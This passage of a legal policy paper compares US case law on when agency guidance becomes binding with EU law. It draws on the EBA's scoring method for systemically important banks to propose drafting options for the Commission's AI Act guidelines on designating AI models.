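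The D.C. Circuit's *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000) states most fully when guidance is binding in practice. The court looked at whether the agency treats the document as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies and states to believe that they must comply. The EPA relied on the document's closing paragraph, which described the policies as "intended solely as guidance". The judges dismissed this as boilerplate that the agency had added to all its guidance since 1991, and said the rest of the document "reads like a ukase", a tsar's decree. When the EPA argued that it might change the guidance later, the judges replied that all laws can change. The court held that the agency had in effect amended its 1992 rule without the required procedure.

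Three years later, in *CropLife America v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit (2003) struck down an EPA directive on whether to consider studies in which pesticide companies had tested their products on people. The court found the directive too definite to stand as guidance, and restored the agency's earlier practice of judging each study on its merits until the EPA made a proper rule.

Agencies have learned from these defeats to choose their words carefully, and Parrillo's interviewees at several agencies described avoiding mandatory language. He found that judges in these cases looked mainly at wording such as "shall" or "may", and he could find only one appeals court decision that clearly rested on rigid application alone. An agency can therefore usually protect itself by loosening the wording, even if its staff still apply the guidance rigidly. *NicQuid* suggests that the Fifth Circuit, at least,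 will also consider how an agency applies its guidance. A company that shows that loose guidance was really a rigid rule can get the rule struck down, but it can't hold the agency to the guidance as a promise.

An agency can avoid this problem by putting its guidance through notice and comment, as FSOC did in 2012, because nobody can then object that it should have consulted the public. The Administrative Procedure Act also exempts rules of agency procedure from notice and comment. A promise to show a company a draft decision is therefore much safer than a promise about how the agency will decide, as long as it really is procedural and does not change the company's substantive rights. An agency that publishes a figure can also grant exceptions when companies make a good case for them, which is the best evidence that its officials are free to depart from it.

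### Why the trap is less sharp in EU law

EU law has no general requirement of notice and comment, so a court can't normally strike down the Commission's guidelines because the Commission skipped that procedure. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court of Justice treated detailed guidelines on fines as a limit on the Commission's discretion and left them in force. A US court that found that an agency had bound itself like this without notice and comment would have had a strong reason to set the guidelines aside.

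In paragraph 9 of the AI Guidelines, for example, the Commission undertakes to base its enforcement action on its published interpretation. The D.C. Circuit listed that practice among the signs of an unlawfully made rule, but in an EU court the undertaking would help a company hold the Commission to what it wrote.

The Commission still can't use guidelines to add duties to the legislation, or to settle a matter that the legislature has reserved for a delegated act, as Meta and TikTok's victory over their supervision fees shows. A rule that a benchmark score decides every designation could fail for the second reason.

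If an EU court finds guidance defective, it will do so later than a US court would. The power companies challenged the EPA's guidance directly, before any dispute over a particular permit. A provider in the EU usually can't do this, so the Commission might use defective guidance for years before a court ruled against it.

### How European supervisors single out banks

EU bank supervisors already use a design between a fixed rule and open discretion. They must identify "other systemically important institutions", banks whose failure would badly damage a national economy even if they are not large by world standards. Article 131(3) of the EU's bank capital directive, reproduced in *Title VII Prudential Supervision*, lists criteria including size, importance for the economy, cross-border activity and interconnectedness. These criteria are about as open as those in Annex XIII, but the article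 also required the European Banking Authority (EBA) to issue guidelines on how to apply its criteria, which it did in December 2014.

The guidelines turn the criteria into a score. Supervisors calculate a bank's share of the national total for each of several indicators, such as assets. They combine the indicators under four headings that each count for a quarter, and express the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank that held 3.5 percent of every total would score 350, the threshold at which supervisors designate a bank automatically. A supervisor can move this threshold between 275 and 425 to suit its banking sector. It can then use its judgement to add banks that score below the threshold, for instance by using further indicators listed in the guidelines.

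The system is still in use. According to the EBA (2026), supervisors identified 172 such banks in 2025 and required them to hold extra capital of 0.25 to 3 percent. The EBA publishes the scores, so a bank can see how it compares with others.

National authorities don't have to follow the guidelines, but they must tell the EBA whether they do and give reasons if they don't. The EBA's *Compliance Table* (2014), last updated in December 2023, shows those reasons. Most authorities comply, but Slovenia raised its threshold to 500, well outside the permitted range, because its banks are small by European standards and compete with foreign banks of the same size that face no such burden. It argued that changing one published number for everyone was more transparent than changing the weights or exempting particular banks.

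France complies with one exception. Since 2020, when scoring an institution that is both a bank and a clearing house, it has left out central clearing, which means standing between the buyers and sellers in a market. The scores are relative, so a surge in clearing at one institution would lower the scores of all the others, even if they had not become less important. A standard that ranks AI models against the leaders could have a similar problem if one developer suddenly moved far ahead.

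Malta gives importance a weight of 40 percent and size 22 percent, so it designates one bank that would not have qualified under the standard weights. Iceland's central bank uses the threshold only as a reference point and leaves the final decision to a committee. Latvia reports that it complies, but says it may leave out a bank that exceeds the threshold only because of its debt securities, which hardly matter in the Latvian market.

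A reader can disagree with any of these choices but can see what each authority did and why. The Commission could copy that transparency fairly easily, but copying the score would be harder because no measure of what an AI model can do is as settled as the assets and deposits that banks regularly report in standard form. The method would suit the Annex XIII criteria on numbers of users better than those on capabilities. The legislature also asked the EBA to write these guidelines, whereas a decisive score for AI models might need a delegated act. If the Commission borrowed the design, it should treat the score as a reason to examine a model before deciding on designation.

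The EBA reviews authorities that apply guidelines it wrote, and in 2017 it found that Estonia was not following the method. The Commission would lack this outside check, because it would write the guidance, apply it and judge its own departures from it. Publishing its reasons would therefore matter more.

### Options for drafting

A regulator can combine several of the options in the table.

| Option | Flexibility | Predictability | Litigation risk |
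|---|---|---|---|
| Factors without weights | High | Low | Few claims that the regulator broke its guidance, but more about poor reasons and unequal treatment |
| Indicative thresholds with exceptions | Medium to high, if officials really grant exceptions | High for most companies, lower near the line | Medium. A threshold that decides every case may be an unlawfully made rule in the US, or need a delegated act in the EU |
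| Firm procedure with open substance | High on the result, low on the steps | High on the steps, low on the result | Low if staff follow the steps. A company can easily prove that they skipped one |
| Review dates | High at each review, lower in between | Good until the next review | Low, though a company may attack a figure that the regulator failed to update |
| A stated method for departures | Medium, because each departure takes work | Medium at first, better as explained departures build up | Lower for departures that follow the method, higher for those that ignore it |
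| Transitional periods | High for changing policy, though the change takes effect later | High for existing products | Fewer claims based on reliance, but possible disputes about who qualifies |

The current Guidelines mostly use the first option for designation, since Annex XIII supplies the factors and the Commission has added no weights. The Commission promised a firm procedure only for rebuttals. It could extend that promise to designation with almost no extra work, because it would have to hear the provider and give reasons anyway. It also would not need to know more about AI capabilities than it does now.

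It would also be easy for the Commission to state how it will depart from its guidance. It could say that it will identify any passage it is departing from, explain what is different about the case, and publish the explanation without the provider's trade secrets. This would make it harder to repeat FSOC's mistake of denying that it had departed from its guidance.

Indicative thresholds need more care, and the Commission may reasonably want to see a few cases before setting them. It could start with reach, which it can measure by counting users. For capabilities, it could name the kinds of evaluation it relies on and either omit the scores or express them as a distance from the leading models, so that they don't become outdated. Naming only the kinds of evaluation also makes the tests harder to game, because a developer can't prepare a model for questions it hasn't seen.

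A review date would partly address the worry about speed. The Commission has set no date for reviewing the Guidelines, so a provider cannot tell whether an old passage still reflects the Commission's thinking. With a yearly review, providers would find out each year, and the Commission would have a natural occasion to change its policy openly before applying the new policy to anyone.

The Commission has the least freedom over transitional periods, because guidelines can't postpone duties that start immediately under the AI Act. It could still promise that, for a stated number of months, it won't fine a newly designated provider that is making a genuine effort to comply. It made a similar promise to companies that signed the Code.
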